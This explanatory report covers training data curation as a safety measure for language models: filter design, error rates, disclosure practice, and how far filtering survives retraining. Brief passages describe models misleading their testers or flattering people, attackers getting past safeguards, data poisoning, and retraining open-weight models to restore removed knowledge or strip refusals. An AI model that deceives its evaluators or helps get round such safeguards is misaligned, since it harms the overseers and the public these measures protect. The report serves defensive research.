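# Curated training data as a defence for language models: what it can and cannot prevent

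## What is training data curation, and what is it meant to prevent?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Chatbots and software agents such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which get most of their knowledge and much of their behaviour from the text their developers choose. Training data curation is any deliberate choice about that text. Developers curate mainly to make models more capable, by removing spam and duplicates and favouring mathematics, code and scientific papers. Some also curate for safety. For example, they may add dialogues in which an assistant declines to help, or remove material that would help someone make a biological weapon, in the hope that nobody can extract information from a model that it never learned.

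### How a model learns from text

Almost all large language models are transformers, neural networks that can draw on the earlier pieces of a text when processing each new piece. These pieces, called tokens, can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. For example, the larger models in K2-Horizon, an open model family from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, according to the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026). Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that did come next.

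The size of the error is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris". A model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 on that token (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. For a text of T tokens, the loss is the average:

loss = −(1/T) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})]

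This formula does not measure whether text is true or decent. It gives each token in a forum insult the same weight as each token in an encyclopedia entry, and a model that gets better at predicting either kind of text also gets better at producing it.

After each batch of text, an algorithm computes the gradient: for every one of the model's parameters (its billions of adjustable numbers), how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. It then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This is where the makeup of the data comes in. For a corpus with K sources, Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, write the training objective as a weighted sum:

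L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + w_K L_K(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L_k for the average loss on source k, and w_k for that source's share of the training text. The shares add up to 1. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

∇L = w₁∇L₁ + w₂∇L₂ + … + w_K∇L_K

Each source of training data shifts the model's parameters in its own direction, in proportion to its share of the data. A curator can remove a source's effect by setting its share to zero.

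The mixture of training data shapes what a model learns, but not always in proportion to each source's share. The parameters move in exact proportion to the weighted sum of the sources' gradients only under stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm. The optimizers that developers use transform the gradient first. The weight given to errors on each source also matters, separately from the amount of text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, trained small models on seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. When they doubled the relative weight of errors on the mathematics without changing the text, the score on GSM8K, a test of school word problems, rose from 27.67 to 38.59 per cent, and the score on a general knowledge test rose slightly. Learning also need not increase in step with a source's share. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions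 in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes thresholds in the mixing ratio.

The most important caveat for safety is that a model can still learn about a subject when a source on it is left out of the training data, because other sources may teach the same thing. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from English documents containing occasional French phrases.

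### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, each with its own data, but few publish the amounts. The K2 Team does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, also gives them. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step with the largest K2-Horizon model, which has 375 billion parameters.

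| Stage | What the model learns from | Olmo 3 | K2-Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, papers, code, mathematics | 5.9 trillion tokens | 15.1 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected text, worked problems, long documents | 100 billion tokens, then 50 billion with long documents | about 1.9 trillion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Prompts with responses to imitate | about 2.27 million examples | 330 billion tokens |
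| Preference training | Pairs of a better and a worse response | 200,000 pairs | not used |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own responses, with scores | about 105,000 prompts | five domains, such as search and tool use |

Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and takes most of the computing power. Web pages made up 76.1 per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens, academic PDFs 13.6 per cent, code 6.9 per cent, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04 per cent. Some pretraining text is synthetic, meaning that it is machine-generated. The K2 Team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining. Curators have far more control over the content of synthetic text than over text crawled from the web.

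Midtraining has no standard definition, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), which uses the term for any phase between pretraining and posttraining, usually shorter than pretraining and longer than posttraining. Its length relative to pretraining varies a lot. SmolLM3, another open model, was pretrained on 8 trillion tokens and midtrained on 3.2 trillion, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Olmo 3's midtraining used about a fortieth as many tokens as its pretraining.

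Everything after that is post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. It uses far less data, at 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, or less than 1 per cent of the total. SFT uses the same loss as before, but on responses worth copying. Roughly 90,000 of Olmo 3's 2.27 million examples, or 4 per cent, come from safety collections. Preference training uses pairs of responses, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Ettinger and colleagues made their pairs simply by taking the better response from a strong model and the worse one from a much weaker model. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives similar numbers for another open model, with about 2.9 million examples and 150,000 pairs.

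In reinforcement learning, unlike the other stages, the curator chooses only the prompts and the scoring rule, not the text the model learns from. The model writes its own responses, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Olmo 3's prompts at this stage cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety set. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on safety tests still rose from 65.3 before this stage to 68.8 after it, and to 83.6 after a longer run. This rise is hard to interpret because some of the chat prompts come from an older collection that included safety material. The order of the stages also varies. The largest K2-Horizon model went through reinforcement learning first and SFT last.

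Rathi and Radford argue that pretraining instils capabilities more or less indiscriminately and that post-training mostly brings them out in usable form. On that view, a refusal learned late in training leaves the underlying capability in place, and someone else can bring it out again. This is a reason to curate trillions of tokens even though an assistant's behaviour seems to come from the last 1 per cent.

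### What a curator can do

There are six basic operations.

- Remove whole documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a list of biology keywords, about 8 per cent of their pretraining corpus.
- Mask the offending words and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford did this with medical text, their harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In one version the model still reads the medical words, but their terms drop out of the loss. In the other, a blank placeholder also replaces the words themselves.
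- Rewrite a document. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used harmful web pages that a language model had rephrased. The new versions keep the useful facts and explain why acting on the rest would be dangerous.
- Label it. The same team's data had a marker for potentially unsafe content at random points in harmful texts. The model learns to predict the marker like any other token, so software can later discard a draft answer as soon as the marker becomes likely.
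- Add text, or repeat text that is already there, which developers call upsampling. Sam and colleagues added dialogues in which an assistant turns down a harmful request and says why. For plain capability reasons, Ettinger and colleagues stretched 137 billion tokens of code to 409 billion.
- Reorder the same text. Li and colleagues gave one model its general knowledge first and its mathematics second, and another model the same tokens the other way round. The first ended with 36.62 per cent on GSM8K and the second with 0.76, having forgotten nearly all the mathematics it had learned.

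Experiments often combine several of these unintentionally. Sam and colleagues, for instance, tested when to introduce safety material by starting it after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of 600 billion tokens. But a later start also meant less safety material, so order and quantity changed together.

### Four dangers

People who call curated data a safeguard may have quite different dangers in mind.

The most familiar threat is a user who asks for harmful help. A curator can remove or mask dangerous knowledge, so that the model can give little help, or add refusals, so that it declines. Refusals alone don't stop every attacker. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its second update, found that sophisticated attackers could get past existing safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts.

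Curation is also meant to guard against someone who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it. No company can control what this person does with the model, and nobody can recall the copies. According to the same update, open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. O'Brien and colleagues found that earlier attempts to make safeguards survive retraining had consistently failed within several hundred training steps. Removal during pretraining addresses this threat most directly, because someone retraining the model can easily switch off a refusal but has to find and supply any missing knowledge. Some curators also add refusals during pretraining, in the hope that they will be harder to remove.

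A model can also behave badly when nobody wants it to, such as by insulting or flattering people or misleading the developers who are testing it. Because the problem is the model's own behaviour, there may be no dangerous fact to remove from the training data. Curators remove toxic text, rewrite or label harmful passages so that they carry a warning, and add examples of good behaviour.

Finally, someone may plant text so that a model picks up a behaviour its developer does not want, which is known as data poisoning. Anyone can publish a web page, and three quarters of Olmo 3's pretraining text came from web pages. To defend against poisoning, a curator has to check where data comes from and screen out or dilute what looks suspicious. This is difficult because, unlike the text involved in the other three dangers, planted text may have been written to fool a filter.

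In practice, developers often do something more basic than this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and personal data from the pretraining corpus, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work. Several leading companies have said they filter for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked.

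### Knowledge and propensity

Two of these dangers depend largely on a model's knowledge, and one on its propensities. Knowledge is what a model can state or use, such as which viral vectors can carry a gene into cells that are not dividing. A model's answer to that question is either right or wrong. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as answering a rude message with an insult, which requires no particular fact.

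O'Brien and colleagues proposed that filtering affects knowledge and propensities differently. They had found that removing biology text left a lasting gap in what their models knew, while other groups had removed toxic or harmful text and ended up with models that were sometimes easier to manipulate. They suggested that precise knowledge comes from a small subset of the training documents, whereas a propensity doesn't depend on precise knowledge. In terms of the weighted sum, a curator can remove nearly all of the pull towards a fact by finding the few sources that teach it. But if thousands of unremarkable sources each pull slightly towards insult or compliance, deleting the worst of them leaves most of the pull in place.

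This hypothesis was offered as speculation. The comparison behind it is loose, because the experiments on biology and toxicity differed in model size, filters and tests as well as in the kind of target. The distinction between knowledge and propensity is also blurry in places. To refuse a request for a toxin, a model has to recognise what the request is about, which takes knowledge, and then decline, which is a propensity. So a filter aimed at one could well change the other. The hypothesis would be weakened if filtered knowledge turned out to be easy to restore, or if some filter reliably removed a bad tendency.

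## How is a training data filter built, and what does it cost?

A pretraining corpus holds hundreds of millions of documents. People cannot read that many, and running a large language model over all of them costs too much. Filter builders therefore start with a cheap, error-prone method and use a more accurate one on only part of the text.

### A keyword list, then a small classifier

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep "biothreat proxy knowledge" out of their models, meaning facts about viruses and laboratory methods that are fairly harmless in themselves but close to what someone making a biological weapon would need. They started from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of test questions and papers that includes 24,453 papers on such topics and 66,360 on general biology.

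The first stage filters documents by keyword. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, read 15,231 of the proxy papers and picked out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. In a second pass, it checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. That left 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "viral assembly" but also "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics". A plain text search then counted the terms in each of 410 million web documents. The 91.58 per cent of documents with fewer than two terms went straight into the training data.

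The remaining 8.42 per cent can go to a second stage, the classifier ModernBERT-Large, which is small enough to run on millions of documents. The team trained it on 198,184 labelled examples. Almost all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the web contains the same facts in many other forms, so the team used a language model to rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. Llama also labelled about 75,000 web pages that the keyword list had caught. The classifier scores each chunk of a document between 0 and 1, and the filter drops the whole document if any chunk scores above a chosen threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold very low, at 0.0105.

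The midtraining data went through both stages of the filter. The keyword list flagged 9.36 per cent of documents and the classifier cleared nearly half of those, so 4.96 per cent were removed. For the pretraining data, the main filtered models used only the keyword list, and all the documents it flagged, 8.42 per cent of the total, were removed. This combination of keyword-only filtering in pretraining and two-stage filtering in midtraining worked best of the versions tested. The resulting models scored close to chance on the hardest biothreat questions, with little loss of performance elsewhere.

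Running both stages on all the data would take 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 0.83 per cent of the 3.14 × 10²² used to train one model. The mixed version took 0.61 per cent. About 70 per cent of the larger figure was for producing labelled examples and training the classifier, not for processing the corpus. Filtering took a larger share of machine time, probably because text searches and small classifiers leave much of the hardware idle. The filtering run occupied 80 graphics processors for a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours, which is 18 per cent of the roughly 15,600 needed to train one model. However, a developer filters each corpus only once, so a larger model trained on the same text would need no extra filtering.

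### Small error rates in a large corpus

Two numbers describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of the dangerous documents that it catches. Precision is the share of the documents it catches that really are dangerous. A lower threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Researchers often combine the two in a single score, F1, which is 1 for a perfect filter:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

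The keyword list of O'Brien and colleagues had a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of 44 per cent on a set of test documents, more than a third of which were dangerous by the researchers' definition. Precision depends heavily on how common dangerous documents are, and they are rare in a web corpus, so the list would probably be less precise there.

Suppose a corpus has 500 million documents, of which 0.1 per cent, or 500,000, are dangerous. A filter with a recall of 95 per cent catches 475,000 of these and misses 25,000. If its false positive rate is 5 per cent, it also wrongly removes almost 25 million of the 499.5 million harmless documents. Its precision, the share of removed documents that are dangerous, is 475,000 / 25,450,000, or 1.9 per cent.

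A second stage could recheck everything the first stage caught and restore 90 per cent of the false positives. The last column of the table shows the results if this stage also lets 5 per cent of the dangerous documents back in.

| | First stage only | With a second stage | With a second stage that also makes mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous documents removed | 475,000 | 475,000 | 451,250 |
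| Dangerous documents missed | 25,000 | 25,000 | 48,750 |
| Harmless documents lost | 24,975,000 | 2,497,500 | 2,497,500 |
| Precision | 1.9% | 16.0% | 15.3% |
| Share of corpus removed | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The second stage processes only a twentieth of the corpus and keeps over 22 million harmless documents from being removed. The filter still removes about five harmless documents for every dangerous one. The second stage can't catch dangerous documents that the first stage missed, so those 25,000 documents stay in the training data. The first stage therefore needs high recall, even if its precision is very low.

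O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filter's recall or false positive rate on their corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They infer that recall was high from their models' limited knowledge of the filtered topic, and say that false positives were probably common. A random sample of what the full two-stage filter removed included a report on oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant, an article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

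These losses hardly changed the models' scores on general tests, and O'Brien and colleagues came to think that filters more often remove too little than too much. That seems right where text is plentiful, but it is less clear for a developer short of good biology papers, because scientific papers made up most of what the filter removed from the midtraining data.

A good score on test documents doesn't guarantee a good filter either. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at Anthropic with several ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. One method, holdout loss, flags any document that a model trained on dangerous text predicts much better than an ordinary model does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules about what to flag, scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96.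 A much smaller model trained on labelled examples reached 0.94.

Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues tried the small model alone and a two-step filter that combined it with Sonnet. The small model alone reduced the newly trained models' knowledge of weapons, but the two-step filter slightly increased it compared with no filtering. They suspect this happened because language models had written the test documents, which look different from real web pages.

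### Filtering word by word

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one sentence on it is about the forbidden subject. Rathi and Radford instead filtered their medical text token by token. They needed examples with every token labelled, and no such collection existed.

Rathi and Radford made the labels with a sparse autoencoder. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild those lists from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few patterns at a time. Many of the patterns match a recognisable topic, such as "references to health and medical information". They used a ready-made autoencoder with about 16,000 patterns for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Claude models wrote a description of each pattern and classified it as medical or not. After the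 researchers discarded unreliable descriptions, 600 medical patterns remained.

The filter labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these patterns at four standard deviations above their average. It then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical pattern at all, so it could catch the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

Gemma was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers used its labels on 8.2 million tokens to train a small classifier. The classifier combines two language models, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left, because the words on either side of "virus" show whether it is a medical or a computer security term. Half of their training text was medical and biological papers. The classifier has 224 million parameters and reached an F1 of 0.894 on web documents not used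 in training, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, which has 395 million parameters.

A version that labelled whole documents scored higher, at 0.941, but its task was easier. In models trained on the filtered text, the token filter removed as much medical ability as the document filter and did less damage to ability in biology.

The filter can then mask the loss on a medical token or replace the token with a blank placeholder. Masking keeps the sentence coherent, but the model may still learn something about medicine from the word. Replacement prevents this but leaves gaps in the text. In Rathi and Radford's tests, models trained with replacement were also harder to retrain on medicine.

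### What wrong labels do

Even the best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11 per cent of tokens. To test how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random and trained new models on the result. Flipping one decision in ten raises the error rate from 11 to about 19 per cent. Small increases made the filter much less effective when the error rate was low, but made less difference once it was high. A real classifier's errors may do more harm than random ones, because it is more likely to miss one kind of text repeatedly, such as a particular language or style, and a model could learn a good deal from the text it misses.

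A developer with a poor classifier can lower the threshold so that the filter removes more text. Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed from 3 to 50 per cent of all tokens. An aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text and a smaller share of everything else, and a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. But the more Rathi and Radford filtered, the worse their models became at those subjects too. The largest model in this test had only 521 million parameters.

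Cruder labels did surprisingly little harm. In one test, Claude labelled whole sentences or documents, and each token took the label of the text around it. The resulting token filters were only slightly worse. In another test, a classifier built on a 13-million-parameter model produced the labels for one built on a 224-million-parameter model. The larger token classifier performed better than the smaller one that produced its labels, but the larger document classifier performed worse than its smaller counterpart.

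These results are encouraging for subjects where good labels are scarce. Expert labels are expensive, and the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, according to O'Brien and colleagues. But Rathi and Radford labelled their data with models far more capable than the ones they trained. A company building the world's most capable model has no stronger model to do the labelling.

### Why the line is hard to draw

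Dangerous text is hard to define as well as to detect, because much of the relevant text is dual-use, meaning that the same facts serve both medicine and weapons. For example, the filter built by O'Brien and colleagues removed a paper about small RNA molecules in the blood of hepatitis B patients. They avoided deciding where the boundary should lie by taking WMDP as their target. Chen and colleagues call it an open question how far a filter can remove harmful information without also affecting legitimate science.

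*If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2025), a theoretical paper without experiments, proposes a limit on how much useful text a filter has to remove. The limit is the share of harmful documents removed, multiplied by the ratio of dual-use documents to useful ones. For example, if one useful document in 200 is dual-use, removing 95 per cent of harmful documents would remove at most 0.475 per cent of the useful ones. The limit holds only if the filter makes no false positives and doesn't remove dual-use documents at a higher rate than other harmful ones. In the earlier worked example, nearly all of the loss came from false positives.

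Young's main proposal is to filter repeatedly. A developer trains a model on the filtered corpus, then uses that model to filter the corpus again. If each round removes a share p of the remaining harmful documents, a fraction (1 − p)ⁿ of the original harmful documents is left after n rounds. With p at 80 per cent, two rounds would leave 4 per cent. Later rounds would probably remove a smaller share, because the first round removes the obvious cases. Young also admits that a model that has seen little harmful text may be worse at recognising it.

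Language is another difficulty. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English text. It removed a French translation exercise about drought monitoring, and they suspect it handled translation exercises poorly in general. Nearly all of their corpus was also in English, so their results are weak evidence of whether such a filter would catch dangerous text in other languages. This matters for commercial developers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists Chinese, French, Spanish, Basque, Breton and Korean among the languages in the training data.

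Text that teaches a skill without naming it may be the hardest to catch. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier detects medical knowledge, but they want to remove whatever makes a model better at medicine. The two mostly overlap, but some passages that improve a model's medical ability could look unrelated to medicine. Like Chen and colleagues, they suggest using influence functions, which estimate how much a given piece of training text changed what a model can do. Neither team tested this.

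Even influence functions might not help with Young's example of a chemistry textbook, an equipment catalogue and a guide to logistics. Each is harmless alone, but together they might help someone make a dangerous substance. Any filter that judges documents one at a time would keep all three. Repeated filtering could leave a corpus in which such combinations are the main remaining danger.

### What developers disclose

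O'Brien and colleagues published their method, error rates on test documents, and the share of text removed. Companies that sell or release models generally disclose much less. In its 2025 model card for gpt-oss, its open-weight model family, OpenAI says it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper on the dangers of releasing the same models, adds that OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology-related datasets.

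Reports from 2026 are not much more informative. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says that its data cleaning and filtering methods included "deduplication and classification". Chen and colleagues gave far more detail a year earlier, including their filter's threshold, but they covered only experimental models and did not report the share of text removed. The safety filtering section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives neither the share of text removed nor any error rates.

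Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that this is meant to make training data more transparent and help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the minimum these summaries should contain.

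Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 describes the removal of illegal content in one sentence, which mentions "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". The company wrote "Not applicable" in the optional field for other information about data processing. The form covers illegal content, but much of the biology that worries safety researchers is legal to publish, so a company could complete the form without mentioning dangerous knowledge. Many summaries are also vague or incomplete, according to the AI Accountability Lab's website *GPAI Training Transparency*. The lab had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models without one.

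Companies have reasons to keep quiet about their filters. O'Brien and colleagues mention competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. A list of everything a filter removed would also be a convenient guide to dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their own filter removed, even though these were only a fairly harmless proxy for such material. But this is no reason to withhold the share of text removed, the filter's recall on test documents or the languages it covers. Outsiders need this information to judge whether a filter is thorough.

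## Does removing dangerous knowledge keep it out of the model?

Whether a filter works depends on what the finished model can do and how long the filter's effect lasts once other people have a copy of the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested both by training a family of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. One used the whole corpus, while the others used filtered versions and repeated a little of the remaining text to reach the same total.

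### Testing for missing knowledge

The biology questions in WMDP, the public test of biothreat proxy knowledge, have four options each, so guessing scores 25 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46 per cent. They had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50 per cent, so its raw score was a poor measure of what it knew.

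They made two harder versions of the test. For the first, they gave three other language models the options without the question and removed every item that these models could guess, which left 868 questions. The second version has 1,076 questions and doesn't show the model the options side by side. Instead, it measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, corrects for length, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice.

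The filtered models scored at about chance on the second version. On the first, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after training to scramble the model's internal processing of text on the forbidden subject. O'Brien and colleagues saw no net loss from filtering on 53 school and university subjects outside biology, or on tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

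Chen and colleagues found a much smaller effect at Anthropic, where they filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. They describe this as a 33 per cent reduction, because they count only the part of the score above chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 0.33

The drop is larger than the measurement error of 0.4 points, and scores for general knowledge, science, code and prose did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so there was little knowledge for the filter to remove. The 33 per cent figure also comes from one filtering threshold that Chen and colleagues chose from several. The study shows that a filter can lower the score, but it is weak evidence of how much dangerous ability a filter would remove from a more capable model.

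Written answers can reveal differences that multiple-choice questions miss. Rathi and Radford tested their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, on two multiple-choice medical exams. The models scored near chance whether the filter had removed whole documents or single tokens. They then asked the models common health questions and had Claude grade the replies. One filtered model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer, while document filtering reduced them less.

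### Compute slowdown

Most of Rathi and Radford's models were too small to pass any exam, filtered or not. To compare them, the researchers measured each model's loss on medical papers and converted it into computing power. Let C be the compute spent on training the filtered model, L its loss on the forget domain, and C₀(L) the compute at which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss. Then

compute slowdown = C / C₀(L)

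A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with document filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with around a 30th of the compute. When a blank placeholder replaced each medical token instead, the model only matched an unfiltered one trained with less than a 7,000th of the compute.

These ratios can be converted into model sizes because Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew roughly with the square of the model's size. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered model does as well on medicine as an unfiltered one with about 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to about 21 million parameters. The smallest model they describe in this series had 61 million, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the unfiltered curve beyond the range they measured and is probably a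 rough estimate.

The ratios also look more dramatic than the differences in loss behind them, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. The usual approximation is a power law:

L = a × C^(−b)

If b is 0.05, a 30-fold slowdown means a loss 19 per cent higher than the unfiltered model's (30^0.05 ≈ 1.19), and a 7,000-fold slowdown means a loss 56 per cent higher. Token filtering does remove more knowledge, but the difference in loss is much smaller than the 230-fold difference in slowdown.

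The same formula accounts for the most encouraging result in the paper, which is that the slowdown grew with the size of the model. Filtered models also get better at medical text as they grow, since other text teaches some of it, but they improve more slowly. Their curve has a smaller exponent, b′. Setting the two losses equal gives

compute slowdown ∝ C^(1 − b′/b)

If b′ were half of b, training with a hundred times the compute would multiply the slowdown by ten.

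Two later studies found the same trend. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping or removing text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. At larger sizes, the filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones on the removed subjects, while the gap on everything else stayed small. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from the remaining text, while more of a large model's improvement comes from facts specific to the subject.

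The other study concerns protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as a chatbot learns from sentences. Biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations and help design new proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They scored the models' predictions of mutations' effects by rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering. From the smallest model to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. Scores on other proteins rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

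### How much retraining brings the knowledge back

Compute slowdown doesn't measure how much retraining an attacker needs, because someone who downloads a filtered model and retrains it on the missing subject starts with a model that already knows grammar, arithmetic and a good deal of neighbouring science. Rathi and Radford measured this separately, by counting the tokens of medical text needed to bring each 1.8-billion-parameter model level with an unfiltered one. They compared filtering with RMU, a popular unlearning method that is applied to a finished model and pushes its internal representations of the forbidden subject towards random noise. Document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, masking the loss on medical tokens took 3 times as many, and replacing the medical tokens took 13 times as many. Document filtering and token replacement therefore differ by a factor of about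 nine in the retraining needed to undo them, compared with a factor of 230 in compute slowdown.

O'Brien and colleagues ran the best-known retraining test. They trained their models on the WMDP collection of biology papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens over two passes. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best safeguards added after training. In an easier test, the researchers retrained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models gained no knowledge of biothreats. This matters because many companies retrain open-weight models for harmless purposes and could remove a safeguard by accident.

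Other experiments make filtering look much more fragile. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a web corpus and trained models with up to 1.03 billion parameters on the rest. After further training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, their largest filtered model matched the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. That is around 16 papers at the average length of those O'Brien and colleagues used. The smallest model needed 130,000 tokens, so larger models were no harder to retrain.

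Maiwald and colleagues also restored their protein models. Restoring the largest one took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end graphics processor and cost 47 to 79 dollars. The table compares these results with Roland and colleagues' retraining test. The shares are calculated from the reported model sizes and training amounts.

| Model and removed subject | Retraining data | Share of original training data | Result |
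|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9-billion-parameter language model, biothreat papers | 305 million tokens | 0.06% | Substantial resistance throughout |
| 1.03-billion-parameter language model, medicine | 0.1 million tokens | 0.0005% | Matched the unfiltered model's loss |
| 5-billion-parameter language model, papers on dual-use subjects and Lisp code | 0.5 million tokens | 0.0005% | Most of the gap remained |
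| 3-billion-parameter protein model, viral proteins | about 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens | 0.25 to 0.4% | Matched the unfiltered model |

The computing figures do not support the conclusion that filtering works for language and fails for proteins. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues, at 10,000 steps, used about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Restoring the largest protein model, for 80 dollars, took between 1.4 and 2.4 × 10¹⁹. Undoing the protein filter therefore took at least as much computation as any attack that the 6.9-billion-parameter language models withstood. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the retraining runs in the earlier study would cost about 50 dollars, and they count this as enough to reverse the filter.

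Model size explains part of the variation among the protein models. The two smallest had recovered by the first check, after less than 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, while the 650-million-parameter model needed about a hundred times that. Larger models learned faster from each batch, but they also had a wider gap to close. Maiwald and colleagues think the compute required could become a real obstacle to recovery in much larger models, but the evidence conflicts. Recovery took a larger share of the original training compute in larger protein models, but a smaller share in Rathi and Radford's larger models.

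The test used to decide whether a model has recovered the removed knowledge probably matters more than scale, and it may explain why 100,000 tokens were enough in one experiment and 500,000 were not in another. Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on web pages and tested them on medical papers. Even the unfiltered model had probably seen few such papers, so a filtered model could catch up partly by learning their layout and phrasing. Roland and colleagues guarded against this by putting general scientific papers in every model's training data, so that the models already knew the format and any remaining gap would reflect the subject. O'Brien and colleagues used questions, where familiarity with the style of a paper helps less. A model with a low loss on medical papers may still be unable to answer a medical question, and the 100,000-token figure probably exaggerates how quickly usable knowledge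 returns.

Two teams tried to use the removed documents to make retraining harder. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the biothreat papers with false information, subtle in one version and blatant in the other, and added these to the midtraining data. The models seemed to relearn the truth slightly more slowly, but their scores on the biothreat questions often went up. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at guessing on biology tests.

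Glarou and Jaggi had more success with a change to the training algorithm. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that changed the parameters to raise the loss on some of the removed documents. Their largest model then needed 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to catch up as it did with filtering alone, but that was still only 2.09 million tokens, or about 335 papers.

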